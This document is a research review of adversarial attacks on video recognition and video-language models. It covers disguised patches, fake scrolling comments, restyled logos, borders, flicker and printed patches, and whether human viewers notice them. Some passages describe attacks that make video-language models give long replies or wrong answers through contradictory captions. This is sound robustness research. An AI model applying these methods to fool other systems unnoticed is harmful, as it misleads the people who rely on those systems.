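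Between about 1,000 and 8,000 queries, this second stage reduced the ℓ2 norm of the noise from 20.0 to 4.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 4.8 to 1.56 for another model, InternVL3, with pixel values on the 0 to 1 scale. The corresponding change per pixel depends on the image size. At 640 by 480 pixels, a common size in one of the test sets, the final norms correspond to typical changes of about 5 and 2 out of 255. At 224 by 224 pixels, they would correspond to about 13 and 5. Fairly faint local noise can therefore prolong a reply when the attacker tailors it to one image.

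Xing and colleagues also used a task with answers that were easier to prolong, since Qwen3-VL-8B normally wrote about 400 tokens. Under attack, it averaged 938 tokens. The same average appears in their test of the first stage alone, so it may have been measured before the attack weakened the patches.

Results for Verbose Images, an older white-box attack that also aims for long replies, suggest that the attack's effect depends on how long the model's replies normally are. Xing and colleagues found that it lengthened Qwen3-VL-8B's replies by 84%. When Tang and colleagues adapted it to video, it raised the average reply length of the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B only from 2.0 to 2.4 tokens. The two studies used different models, inputs and questions, so comparing them can't separate the effect of short answers from that of video.

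### Small areas with no strength limit

Research on video classifiers has often removed the strength limit when reducing the area. *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (2020), a paper on defences, uses a limit of 4 out of 255 for noise over whole UCF-101 videos, but 255 for noise in a border 10 pixels wide or at 100 scattered pixels per frame. A limit of 255 allows any pixel value, so these attacks amount to replacement patches.

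Lo and Patel (2020) introduced the scattered-pixel attack in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*. They class it as an ℓ0 attack and compare it to salt-and-pepper noise. Kinfu and Vidal describe a bounded alternative for video, masked PGD, which applies an ordinary ℓ∞ limit inside a randomly placed patch.

A single perturbation shared across many videos can also succeed while changing very few pixels. In *Universal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, Li and Wang (2021) changed only 1% of the pixels, and a 3D-ResNet classifier then recognised at most 5% of the videos in tests on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. They also adapted the method to patches in selected frames and to single pixels.

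Li and Wang describe sparse attacks in general as making larger, perceptible changes to selected pixels, so the 1% figure doesn't mean the noise was faint.

Recent work on robots usually limits the patch's area but not its contents. Lu, Yu and colleagues cap the area, and Han and colleagues restrict their patch to a small region but place no norm limit on its contents. Both designs suit physical attacks, in which the attacker controls an object in front of the camera rather than the pixels in the video file.

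### Why printed patches need strong contrast

A sticker can't add faint noise to the surface beneath it, because it hides that surface. A printed patch is therefore a replacement patch, and its pattern has to remain visible to the model after several kinds of damage:

- Printers reproduce fewer colours than screens, so similar shades can merge.
- At a distance, each camera pixel averages several printed dots.
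- Camera sensors add random variation, especially in dim light.
- Image and video compression discards fine detail, and faint detail is the easiest to lose.

Distance alone can erase a faint pattern. Suppose neighbouring dots are randomly lighter or darker than the background by 4 out of 255. If each camera pixel averages a block of n by n dots, the typical contrast falls by a factor of n. At four times the distance at which one dot fills one pixel, n is 4 and the contrast is about 1 out of 255, the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record. A pattern that starts with a contrast of 100 would still have about 25. Larger blocks of colour lose less contrast to averaging than fine dots do, but they leave the attacker fewer independent values to adjust.

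Faint digital attacks avoid these problems. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar tested TokRA at the same resolution and frame rate they had computed the noise for, and the noise didn't have to survive compression or rescaling. Their limit of 1 out of 255 is therefore the strength needed under ideal conditions.

*Across Viewpoints and Time* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests printed patches on models that recognise an action or predict the next one. Its attack, TARA, trains one round pattern that stays attached to an object while the object and the camera move. The pattern covers about 2% to 3% of the picture on average and can use the full range of colours. During training, the attacker has full access to the model and warps the pattern to follow a flat surface in each clip, leaving out any part that a hand or another object would hide.

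To measure the effect of printing, Xia and colleagues compared the pattern inserted digitally into real recordings with the same pattern printed and filmed. The table gives the percentage of initially correct predictions that became wrong for one model, V-JEPA2-L.

| Pattern | Predicting the next action | Recognising the action |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted digitally | 32.4% | 25.8% |
| Printed and filmed | 32.1% | 28.2% |

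Printing and filming the pattern made little difference. Each recording was compared with one that had a plain white patch in the same place, so the errors were not simply due to the patch hiding part of the scene.

Simulated brightness changes, random noise and JPEG compression left TARA's success fairly stable, while strong blur reduced it, especially when the model had to predict the next action. A change in brightness lightens or darkens neighbouring dots together, which largely preserves the differences between them. Blur averages those differences away, as distance does.

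Movement was a bigger obstacle than printing. When Xia and colleagues trained the pattern at a fixed position in the centre of the picture, it caused errors on only 6.6% of new clips, averaged over three models that predict the next action. That was barely more than the 5.4% for a random pattern. Training along the tracked paths raised the figure to 41.1%. On new footage, the fully trained pattern caused V-JEPA2-L to make errors on 43.2% of clips when the pattern followed paths from training, but on 28.8% when the paths were new.

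Xia and colleagues never limited the strength of the pattern, so their tests don't show how much contrast a printed patch needs. DRIFT's threshold, between 13 and 26 out of 255, comes from simulations in which the patch always appeared at the same place and size in the image. A printed patch seen from changing distances would probably need more contrast.

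## Can a visible patch pass unnoticed because it looks ordinary?

A visible patch can escape attention if it looks like the comments, captions, logos or borders that people are used to seeing in online videos. It can then use strong colours that no ordinary norm budget would allow. But the attacker has to keep to shapes, colours and positions that viewers expect, which leaves fewer ways to fool the model.

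### Comments that scroll across the picture

Chen and colleagues' 2021 attack imitates the scrolling comments known as bullet-screen comments or danmaku. Bilibili in China is one of the best-known sites that use them. According to *SmartBullets* (2019), a paper on filtering these comments, each one belongs to a particular scene, and everyone who watches the video can see it.

Each fake comment is a sentence about the first frame, generated by an image-captioning model. The attack overlays it on the video in white text that moves one pixel to the left per frame. The black-box attacker then searches for each comment's starting coordinates and opacity, which is only 12 numbers for four comments.

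If α is the opacity, from 127 (about half) to 255 (solid), a white comment changes a pixel as follows:

new value = (255 × α + old value × (255 − α)) / 255

Even at the lowest opacity, a grey pixel with a value of 120 rises to 187. The scene shows through the text, but the change of 67 far exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 8 or 16. On a plain background of that grey, comments covering 7.5% of the video would have a MAP of at least 5.

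A small neural network proposes the positions and opacities and learns from a reward:

reward = log(1 − P(y | x_adv)) − λ × overlap

Here P is the model's probability for the correct label, and the overlap is the area that comments share, divided by the total area they cover. The weight λ is just 0.001, but an attack succeeds only if the label is wrong and no comments overlap. When several proposals succeed at once, the attack keeps the one that hides the least of the visually important region.

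Chen and colleagues tested different numbers of comments against C3D on 101 videos, one for each action in UCF-101.

| Comments | Occluded area | Fooling rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1% | 68.3% | 9,084 |
| 3 | 5.5% | 72.3% | 8,089 |
| 4 | 7.3% | 79.2% | 7,005 |
| 5 | 8.9% | 79.2% | 7,292 |
| 6 | 10.0% | 73.3% | 8,233 |

Success rose with area at first, then fell because crowded comments are more likely to overlap. The fall at six comments is therefore weak evidence of how well a larger area fools the model, and it is a difference of only six videos. The fooling rate also rose with font size, from 78.2% at size 7 to 82.1% at size 11, then fell to 76.2% at size 13.

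The typeface also affected the success rate. Comments in DejaVu Serif fooled C3D on 80.2% of videos and covered 7.6% of the picture. The condensed version of the same typeface covered more of the picture, 8.8%, but fooled C3D on only 67.3% of videos.

In their main tests, Chen and colleagues used two UCF-101 videos per action and compared four comments with a single white square. They also placed the comments at random, making as many attempts as the trained search. LRCN is a recurrent classifier, and I3D-Slow is one of the two pathways of SlowFast.

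| Classifier | Comments: fooled | Comments: area | Square: fooled | Square: area | Random comments: fooled | Random comments: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 90.1% | 7.5% | 73.3% | 16.9% | 68.8% | 9.0% |
| LRCN | 99.5% | 5.5% | 97.4% | 14.0% | 97.4% | 8.6% |
| I3D-Slow | 96.5% | 5.8% | 92.1% | 14.6% | 89.6% | 8.2% |

The comments fooled C3D more often than the square did while covering less than half the area. Chen and colleagues suggest that scattered text interferes with more of the scene. On HMDB-51, however, the square had a slightly higher success rate against both C3D (92.2% vs. 91.2%) and I3D-Slow (100% vs. 99.0%), though the comments still covered less than half as much of the picture.

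The comparison has some weaknesses. Chen and colleagues describe the square as having the same area as the comments, but its reported area is about twice as large. They may have matched it to the rectangles around the text rather than the letters. The square was also plain white, so the test doesn't show how comments compare with a coloured or textured patch. The same settings fooled C3D on 90.1% of videos in the main comparison but only 80.2% in the tuning tests. The different sample of videos may explain the gap.

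Random placement worked well enough to suggest that almost any text can fool some of these models. LRCN mislabelled 97.4% of videos after a random search, although it had correctly recognised only 65% of the UCF-101 test set before the attack.

Chen and colleagues used a saliency map, a computer prediction of where people look first, to show that the comments were inconspicuous. In their example, the square stood out but the comments didn't. They didn't test the comments on viewers. Sites such as Bilibili and Tencent Video let viewers filter out comments, according to *SmartBullets*, but a filter can't remove fake comments that are part of the picture. Switching comments off therefore exposes the attack, as Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*. Chen and colleagues' published algorithm also appears to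 use the same sentence for every comment in a video, and real viewers would be unlikely to all write the same thing.

### A restyled logo near a corner

LogoStyleFool, the 2023 attack by Cao and colleagues, disguises the patch as a logo. It has three stages, described here for a targeted attack:

1. It starts with small images of random colours and alters them until the classifier gives each one, enlarged to the size of the video, the label the attacker wants. These images supply colours and textures, so they don't need to look natural.
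2. It repaints real logos in these styles. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the logo, style, size and position.
3. It adds noise inside the logo, within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, until the classifier gives the chosen label.

The agent's reward puts a price on looking ordinary:

reward = log P(target label) − 0.004 × area − 0.2 × distance to the nearest corner

The reward penalises the logo's area and its distance from a corner, both measured in pixels. The logo is between 24 and 32 pixels a side, or 4.6% to 8.2% of a 112-by-112 frame. Going from the smallest logo to the largest lowers the reward by 1.8 points, so it increases the total reward only if it makes the target label more than six times as probable. Moving the logo five pixels further from a corner lowers the reward by one point, and the label must become 2.7 times as probable to offset that. Even with this penalty, the average distance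 in targeted attacks was 13.6 pixels, about an eighth of the frame's width.

The table gives the fooling rate in targeted attacks before and after the noise stage.

| Dataset | Classifier | ℓ∞: logo only | ℓ∞: with noise | ℓ2: logo only | ℓ2: with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | C3D | 9% | 49% | 8% | 58% |
| UCF-101 | I3D | 6% | 42% | 5% | 31% |
| HMDB-51 | C3D | 14% | 63% | 11% | 73% |
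| HMDB-51 | I3D | 18% | 69% | 16% | 64% |

Cao and colleagues also adapted the bullet-screen attack to targeted attacks. It succeeded on 14% to 21% of videos, more in every row of the table than the logo achieved without noise. It used far more queries, about 28,000 to 34,000 compared with 1,400 to 4,500 for the first two logo stages. Still, the results don't suggest that a logo is a better disguise than comments for fooling a classifier. LogoStyleFool did better overall because it could refine the pixels inside the patch, which is harder with comments that move from frame to frame.

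The prepared style images also helped the attack succeed. When Cao and colleagues replaced them with random ones, the fooling rate in targeted attacks on C3D dropped to 29%. But random styles worked well in untargeted attacks, because almost any odd texture pushed the model towards some wrong label. These attacks succeeded on 96% of videos and needed fewer queries than the standard method.

The penalties that keep the logo inconspicuous also make it less effective on its own. Without the area penalty, the average logo in targeted attacks grew from 647 to 977 pixels, or from 5.2% to 7.8% of the frame. Without the distance penalty, the average distance from a corner rose from 13.6 to 37.1 pixels. Either change roughly doubled the success rate of the logo alone, to 17% and 19% respectively. After the noise stage, the fooling rates were 55% and 53%. Cao and colleagues call this a small improvement.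 It is an improvement on the ℓ∞ version (49%), but not on the ℓ2 version (58%), which is the one whose logo sizes match those in the test. The noise stage therefore seems to make up for most of the success lost by keeping the logo small and near a corner.

An undisguised patch can succeed more often, and with fewer queries, than a disguised one. Cao and colleagues tested Sparse-RS, which searches for patches of random colours, using patches of the same area. It succeeded on 76% of videos after about 4,300 queries, while targeted LogoStyleFool attacks on C3D needed about 26,000 queries. The gap was smaller in later tests by Tang, Cao and colleagues, where Sparse-RS succeeded on 57% of videos and LogoStyleFool on 44%.

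The noise inside the logo isn't especially faint in targeted attacks, where its average ℓ2 length was 10.89, compared with 1.17 in untargeted ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the other settings suggest, the typical change in a logo of average size is about 16 out of 255 for targeted attacks and less than 2 for untargeted ones. The busy pattern of a restyled logo may help hide the stronger noise.

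Cao and colleagues also varied the step size η in targeted attacks on 20 videos.

| Step size η | Fooling rate | Queries in the noise stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 32,396 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 26,006 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 23,741 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 27,816 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 28,139 |

They chose a step size of 0.2 and suggest that the search can get stuck if the steps are too small or too large. The evidence is stronger for small steps than for large ones, since the difference between 50% and 40% is only two videos. In untargeted attacks, every step size succeeded on all 20 videos, but a step of 0.05 needed more than eight times as many queries in the noise stage as a step of 0.2.

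### Do the limits on the logo noise hold?

Cao and colleagues state two theorems that are meant to guarantee that the noise stays small. Neither follows from its proof.

The ℓ2 theorem is the limit quoted earlier, ‖M ⊙ δ‖₂ ≤ η√(aK), where a is the logo's share of the frame and K is the number of steps. The wave patterns from different steps are orthogonal before the attack crops them to the logo, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add. Each pattern has length η, so the noise over the whole frame has length at most η√K. Multiplying this by √a gives the theorem's limit.

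The proof's only reason for the extra factor is that the mask M consists of zeros and ones. Such a mask can't make the noise longer, but the noise shrinks by √a only if its energy (the sum of the squared changes) is spread evenly over the frame.

A row of four pixels gives a counterexample to the theorem. One of its wave patterns is η × (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), which has length η. If the logo covers only the first pixel, a is 1/4, and the theorem limits the noise in the logo after one step to 0.5η, but the actual noise is 0.65η.

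Averaged over all the wave patterns, every pixel receives the same share of the energy. The formula is therefore a fair estimate for patterns chosen at random, and so is the link between logo size and number of steps described earlier. Neither is guaranteed to hold in an actual attack, which keeps only the patterns that help it succeed. These smooth waves are also strongest at the edges of the frame, close to where the attack tends to put its logo.

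The paper's measurements cast doubt on the ℓ2 limit. Even if every query in the noise stage counted as a step, the formula would give limits of 6.8 to 8.0 for the four sets of targeted ℓ2 attacks, but the reported average length of the noise is 10.89. That average may include failed attacks, which can continue for up to 300,000 queries, so the conflict isn't conclusive. The looser limit, η√K, would be about 31 for C3D on UCF-101.

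The theorem for ℓ∞ has the same form, with the budget ε in place of the step size:

‖M ⊙ δ‖∞ ≤ ε√(aK)

Here the factor √a has no evident basis, because cropping the noise to a smaller logo doesn't reduce the changes that remain. The factor √K isn't justified either, since if each of K steps can change a pixel by up to ε, the changes could in principle add up to Kε.

With the paper's settings, the limit is also too high to restrict anything. The budget ε is 0.1, the average logo covers 5.15% of the frame, and the noise stage takes about 23,700 queries on average in targeted attacks on C3D. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, but the formula allows a change of 3.5 with one query per step and 2 with three queries per step. The limit exceeds the pixel range after about 1,940 steps.

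The attack may still have an effective ℓ∞ limit. The paper's formula clips each step to ε separately, which has no effect because one wave pattern changes a value by less than 0.004. But the supplement describes returning the video to the permitted range after every update. If the attack applies this to the total noise, no value can change by more than 0.1 (25.5 on a 255-point scale), and the theorem isn't needed. In either case, the limit applies only to the added noise, not to the logo.

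### SLA: fewer queries with square changes

Tang, Cao and colleagues kept the idea of a restyled logo but changed how the attack searches for noise. Their Stylized Logo Attack (SLA) picks a random square inside the logo and tries raising or lowering all the square's values together. If either change makes the target label more probable, the attack keeps the better one. It uses the same kind of search to prepare the style images.

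The table compares the two methods in targeted attacks on C3D, using the later paper's results for both.

| Dataset | LogoStyleFool: fooled | SLA: fooled | LogoStyleFool: queries | SLA: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 44% | 65% | 22,994 | 9,288 |
| HMDB-51 | 46% | 76% | 18,201 | 7,124 |
| Kinetics-400 | 22% | 39% | 21,093 | 17,641 |
| Kinetics-700 | 24% | 54% | 21,733 | 18,054 |

SLA also did better against I3D on all four datasets. As before, most of its targeted successes depended on the noise stage. On UCF-101, the restyled logo alone made C3D predict the chosen label on only 11% of videos, compared with 8% for LogoStyleFool.

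Tang, Cao and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the larger area that each step changes. The strength of each step probably matters too. Both attacks use a step size of 0.2 but define it differently. In LogoStyleFool it is the length of a wave spread over the whole frame, so each value changes by less than 1 out of 255, and the mask removes most of the wave. In SLA every value in the square can change by up to 51 out of 255 before the budget is applied. The main text of the SLA paper keeps a norm budget but has no counterpart to the two theorems.

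In SLA's tests, the size and position penalties didn't appear to reduce success. The targeted fooling rate on UCF-101 was 58% without the area penalty and 62% without the distance penalty, slightly lower than the standard attack's 65%. The reported logo sizes are hard to reconcile. The paper gives an average of 853 pixels for the standard targeted attack, which would be 6.8% of the frame, but its main results list an occluded area of 4.88%.

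Both logo attacks keep the logo in the same place throughout the clip, so it doesn't flicker and looks like a channel's mark. Tang, Cao and colleagues, who tested SLA on viewers, acknowledge that a static logo may be more noticeable in a moving scene. They suggest that future work attach the logo to a person's clothes.

### Repainting part of the scene

An attacker can also change the appearance of something already in the video instead of adding an object. Cao, Li and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *LocalStyleFool*, partly because they thought bullet-screen comments and unrelated stickers were obvious enough to alert people.

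Their attack uses the Segment Anything Model to divide the first frame into regions, such as a person or a playing field. It ranks the regions by size and by how strongly an image classifier responds to them. It then tracks the chosen regions through the video and repaints them with colours and textures from regions of another video. In a targeted attack, that video belongs to the class the attacker wants. If the label is still not the desired one, the attack adds noise, using NES to estimate the gradient.

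The attack succeeded on every test video, but targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101 took an average of 70,425 queries, compared with 2,910 for STDE's rectangular patches. Untargeted attacks took 3,575 queries on average. Across the experiments, repainting alone caused an untargeted error on 53% of videos, and on 81.3% against one classifier on Kinetics-700.

Cao, Li and colleagues asked people to rate how natural the videos looked, from 1 to 5, and analysed 97 valid responses. Repainted videos averaged 3.45, close to the 3.60 for clean videos. An earlier attack that restyled the whole picture scored 3.06, and STDE scored 2.32. When people compared a repainted video with a clean one, 34.0% thought only the repainted one was real, 37.1% thought only the clean one was real, and most of the rest thought both were real.

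These ratings are the best evidence here that a visible change can look ordinary, but the change isn't a small patch. A repainted region can be as large as a playing field, and the attack sets a minimum rather than a maximum for the total area it repaints. The change is hard to notice because it follows the outlines of real objects and moves with them. A viewer who knew the original colours could still spot the difference.

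### A border that leaves the picture intact

In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) put the patch in a border around the picture. Their imagined attacker wants to get a forbidden video past a site's filter without hiding or distorting any of its content, so the border can be visible as long as it doesn't distract viewers.

The attacker has full access to the classifier and trains one border to work on any video. The same border surrounds every frame, so it doesn't flicker. Żołna and colleagues tested it on UCF-101 with a 3D ResNeXt-101 classifier and frames of 112 by 112 pixels.

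| Border width, pixels | Border's share of the enlarged frame | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No border | 0% | 85.95% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 65.77% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 22.12% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 9.45% |
| 4 | 12.9% | 2.05% |

Accuracy fell most when the border widened from one pixel to two. Video classifiers are rarely tested across a range of sizes like this, although the test used one border for all videos rather than a patch made for each. A four-pixel border of random colours lowered accuracy only to 79.74%, and a black one to 84.59%, so the trained pattern caused nearly all of the loss in accuracy.

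An ℓp norm can't measure this attack in the usual way because the new video has more pixels than the original, so the two can't be subtracted value by value. If we compare only the original pixels, every ℓp norm of the difference is zero.

The border is more visible than its width in pixels suggests. The four-pixel border would be 40 pixels thick if scaled up to fit a video 1,120 pixels high, and its colours are unrestricted. In similar tests on still images, the classifier often labelled framed pictures "maypole", which Żołna and colleagues attribute to the bright colours of maypoles. People are used to plain borders on videos, but a strip of coloured noise may look odd. The paper includes no study of whether viewers notice it.

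Resizing can also weaken a thin border because it blends the border with the picture. On still images, a one-pixel border reduced accuracy from 76.13% to 10.53%. When the framed picture was shrunk to the size of the unframed original, accuracy fell only to 56.12%. With a four-pixel border, accuracy after shrinking was 1.19%.

### Ordinary text and newer models

Classifiers such as C3D learned to recognise actions, not words, so a fake comment affects them only as a pattern of white shapes. Video-language models can read, so an attacker has a simpler option. In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) added captions that contradicted the video and matched a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. One caption described a person cutting metal while the video showed someone securing wooden beams.

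The captions reduced Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy by 49.6 percentage points on questions from the LLaVA-Video dataset and by 36.6 points on questions from TemporalBench. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the reductions were 1.1 and 15.2 points. The attack relied on the meaning of the words, so it didn't have to optimise the pixels or query the target model. Captions are common in videos, but a viewer may notice that these don't match the scene.

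A small picture in a corner may fail to influence a video-language model. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) describes inserting a harmful clip in a small, clearly visible window. The models compress each frame before interpreting it and often discard small regions near the edge, so the clip doesn't affect their answers. However, that clip was ordinary footage that hadn't been optimised to influence the model. The VidDoS patch, which was optimised but not disguised, did change a model's answers from a corner.

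## Does a small norm mean that people do not notice?

Papers on video attacks often treat three different claims as one: that the perturbation has a small norm, that the altered video gets a high image-quality score, and that viewers don't notice anything wrong. A computer can check the first two, but researchers can only test the third by showing the videos to people.

Cao and colleagues write that the norm limits in LogoStyleFool "assure the video's naturalness and temporal consistency". Those limits apply only to the noise inside the logo, and no ℓp norm measures whether a change is steady or flickers. Jiang and colleagues call STDE's patches less perceptible than bullet-screen comments because the patches cover less of the video and get better image-quality scores. Neither paper reports a test on viewers.

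The practice of using ℓp-norm budgets to keep attacks inconspicuous comes from research on still images. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 well-cited ones used ℓp norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

### Testing norms on people

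In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked people to label small altered images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. People could label two images differently even when both were the same distance from the original under ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Sen and colleagues object that people usually notice a change long before it makes them mislabel a picture. Sen and colleagues therefore measured the point at which a change first becomes visible.

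Sixty-eight people took part online, and the results include only the 42 who passed attention checks. Each person saw a 299 × 299 pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a change to it step by step until the change was just noticeable. Most of the changes shifted every affected pixel value by the same amount, making dark values lighter and light values darker. The table gives the median strength, out of 255, at which people noticed the change.

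| Photograph | First change | Noticed at | Second change | Noticed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Block of 8 × 12 pixels | 35 | Block of 101 × 101 pixels | 12 |
| Cat | 288 scattered red values | 62 | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | 288 scattered red values | 57.5 | All three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 31 |
| Panda | Block of 101 × 101 pixels | 6 | Whole image | 9.5 |

In the second and third rows, both changes affect 288 values, so at equal strength they have the same size under every ℓp norm. People still noticed the change much sooner when it was around the cat's eyes or affected all three colours of a pixel, and no choice of p can account for that difference.

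The two blocks on the cat, which cover about 0.1% and 11% of the picture, show how visibility depends on patch size. A norm that predicted visibility would have the same value for both blocks at the point where people noticed them. Instead, the larger block's value is 36 times the smaller one's under ℓ1, 3.5 times under ℓ2, and only a third of it under ℓ∞. The ℓ3 norm comes closer, with a ratio of 1.6. It was also the best approximation across all the measures that Sen and colleagues tested, though it still fitted poorly.

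If visibility did follow ℓ3, a patch covering 5% of the frame could be 2.7 times as strong as noise over the whole frame before people noticed it. ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets set for full-frame noise would allow a stronger, visible patch, while an ℓ∞ budget would be stricter than necessary.

The panda image shows that even an ℓ∞ budget can be too loose to keep a change inconspicuous. People noticed the large block at a lower strength than the same kind of change over the whole image, although the block is smaller under every other norm. Sen and colleagues suggest that the animal's black and white fur made the block's boundary stand out. Confining a change to a patch can therefore make it easier to see, because the patch has a boundary that full-frame noise lacks.

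People were more sensitive to adversarial noise. On the panda image, they noticed noise from a standard one-step attack at a median ℓ1 norm of 1,068,581, which is an average change of about 4 out of 255. Researchers often use a limit of 4 for attacks, and roughly half of the participants saw the noise at that level. However, they knew that a change was coming and could go back to the original, so a casual viewer of a video would probably miss more.

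Other papers on still images also conclude that norms are a poor guide to what people notice. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected people's ratings of how closely adversarial images resembled the originals, and report that ℓp norms don't correlate with human judgement. They tested 15 image-quality measures as possible replacements. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses human judgement within the search for an adversarial image, and argues that closeness under a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

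*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives simple examples in which the size of the norm does not match how much people notice. Rotating or shifting an image slightly can produce a large norm, although people hardly see the difference. Removing a few important edges produces a small norm but can change what people see.

Texture also affects whether people notice a change. Dutta and Zhang explain in the IAP paper that people are less sensitive to changes in heavily textured areas than to changes on edges. A change of 8 may be invisible in grass but visible in a clear sky, although its norm is the same in both places.

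### Flicker and its rate of change

The ℓp norm of a perturbation also does not depend on the order in which its values appear over time. Suppose an attacker brightens or darkens a patch by 4 in each of eight frames. In one version the patch is brighter for four frames and darker for the next four, and in the other it alternates on every frame. Both versions have the same ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but the second flickers.

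Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, designed an attack around this difference. It adds a single colour to each whole frame, so the noise has no pattern within a frame and can pass for a change in the lighting. A 90-frame clip needs only 270 numbers, one for each colour in each frame. The attacker has full access to the model and minimises

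classification loss + λ(β₁D₁ + β₂D₂)

where the loss is small when the model gives a wrong label, and λ, β₁ and β₂ set the weights of the penalties. If δₜ is the colour added to frame t, the penalties are

D₁ = average of δₜ²

D₂ = average of (δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)² + average of (δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁)²

D₁ limits the size of the flicker, which Pony and colleagues call its thickness. D₂ limits the flicker's roughness. Its first part penalises differences between neighbouring frames, and its second part penalises sudden spikes and reversals.

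They report thickness as the average absolute change to the pixel values, and roughness as the average absolute difference in that change from one frame to the next, both as a percentage of the pixel range. In the eight-frame example, the two versions have the same thickness, but the alternating one is four times as rough, counting the step from the last frame back to the first.

To show the trade-off, Pony and colleagues attacked one juggling video twice, once with each penalty alone. They chose a video that was hard to attack so that the flicker would be large enough to compare. Both versions fooled I3D.

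| Penalty used | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | 2.97% (7.6 out of 255) | 4.84% (12.3 out of 255) |
| Rate of change only | 7.45% (19.0 out of 255) | 2.20% (5.6 out of 255) |

Pony and colleagues say the smoother flicker is less noticeable, although it is two and a half times as large. If they are right, ranking the two by their average change puts them in the wrong order. But this is their own impression of one video, and they didn't test it on viewers.

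Attacks made separately for each video fooled I3D every time with little flicker, at an average thickness of 1.0% (about 2.6 out of 255) and a roughness of 0.83%. A single pattern for all videos fooled I3D on 93.0% of them, but its thickness was 15.5% (about 40 out of 255). When Pony and colleagues shuffled that pattern's values among the frames and colours, it fooled I3D on only 42.0% of videos. Shuffling leaves every ℓp norm unchanged, so the order of the values affects the model as well as the viewer.

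They also produced the flicker in a real room with a coloured LED bulb. They acknowledge that the universal version was visible, but suggest that people might see a flickering light without suspecting an attack. Like the claim about logos and captions, this one is about disguise and needs to be tested on viewers.

Pony and colleagues argue against confining noise to a few frames because people can detect the unnatural pattern. However, viewers in Hwang and colleagues' test rarely noticed a single altered frame and easily spotted noise that flickered throughout the video. The findings could differ because Hwang and colleagues used fine noise that was new in every frame, while Pony and colleagues change the colour of the whole picture and can make it drift slowly. A single brief change or a slow continuous one may escape notice, while repeated switching is harder to miss. A patch that appears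 in scattered key frames switches on and off repeatedly, but nobody in these studies varied the number of switches while keeping the noise the same.

### Measuring inconsistency over time

Roughness works for flicker that covers the whole frame because it compares only the added colours. For a complete altered video, researchers have to separate flicker from ordinary movement. A common measure is the warping error, which Tang, Cao and colleagues use to test their logo attack, SLA. To compare two frames, a program does the following:

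1. It estimates how each part of the scene moved between them, known as the optical flow.
2. It shifts the pixels of one frame along those paths to predict the other.
3. It ignores pixels that something hid or uncovered in between.
4. It averages the absolute difference between the predicted and actual pixel values.

The full measure compares each frame with the one before it and with the first frame of the clip, adds the two errors, and averages the result over the clip:

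warping error = average over t of [E(frame t, frame 1) + E(frame t, frame t − 1)]

Comparing each frame with the previous one picks up sudden changes, and comparing it with the first frame picks up slow drift. If a ball moves across the screen without changing colour, the error should be close to zero. If a patch appears in one frame and vanishes in the next, the program can't predict it from movement, so the error rises.

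In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, the scores were 3.76 for LogoStyleFool, 3.80 for bullet-screen comments, 4.38 for SLA and 4.98 for random-colour patches from Sparse-RS. Tang, Cao and colleagues conclude that restyled logos keep the video smooth, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence of this. In the earlier LogoStyleFool paper, bullet-screen comments scored 5.07 on the same model and dataset. That change between papers is larger than the differences between most of the attacks. Neither paper's comparison includes a score for clean videos, which also have some warping error because flow estimates are imperfect.

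PatchAttack, which uses rectangles of plain colour, scored far higher, with 75.62 in the same test and 303.34 on I3D with HMDB-51. The second score is hard to explain. The rectangles covered 4.72% of the video, so even if they switched between black and white they could add only about 48 on the 0 to 255 scale, unless they also distorted the flow estimate elsewhere. The paper doesn't state its scale. It attributes the high scores to the plain colours, but a plain rectangle that stayed in place would hardly change from frame to frame.

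The warping error can also be low when a change is obvious. A bright logo that never moves is easy to predict, so it adds almost nothing to the score. The measure also averages over the whole frame, which dilutes the flicker of a small patch just as MAP dilutes the patch's strength.

### Why a stray rectangle can outscore a caption

Image-quality scores seem closer to measuring human perception than ℓp norms do, and some were designed to measure it. Jiang and colleagues use four such scores to compare STDE's rectangles with bullet-screen comments. The table gives three of the four scores for attacks on C3D.

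| Attack | SSIM | PSNR | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDE rectangles | 0.978 | 34.0 dB | 120.2 |
| Bullet-screen comments | 0.864 | 22.7 dB | 430.3 |

Higher values of SSIM and PSNR are better. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

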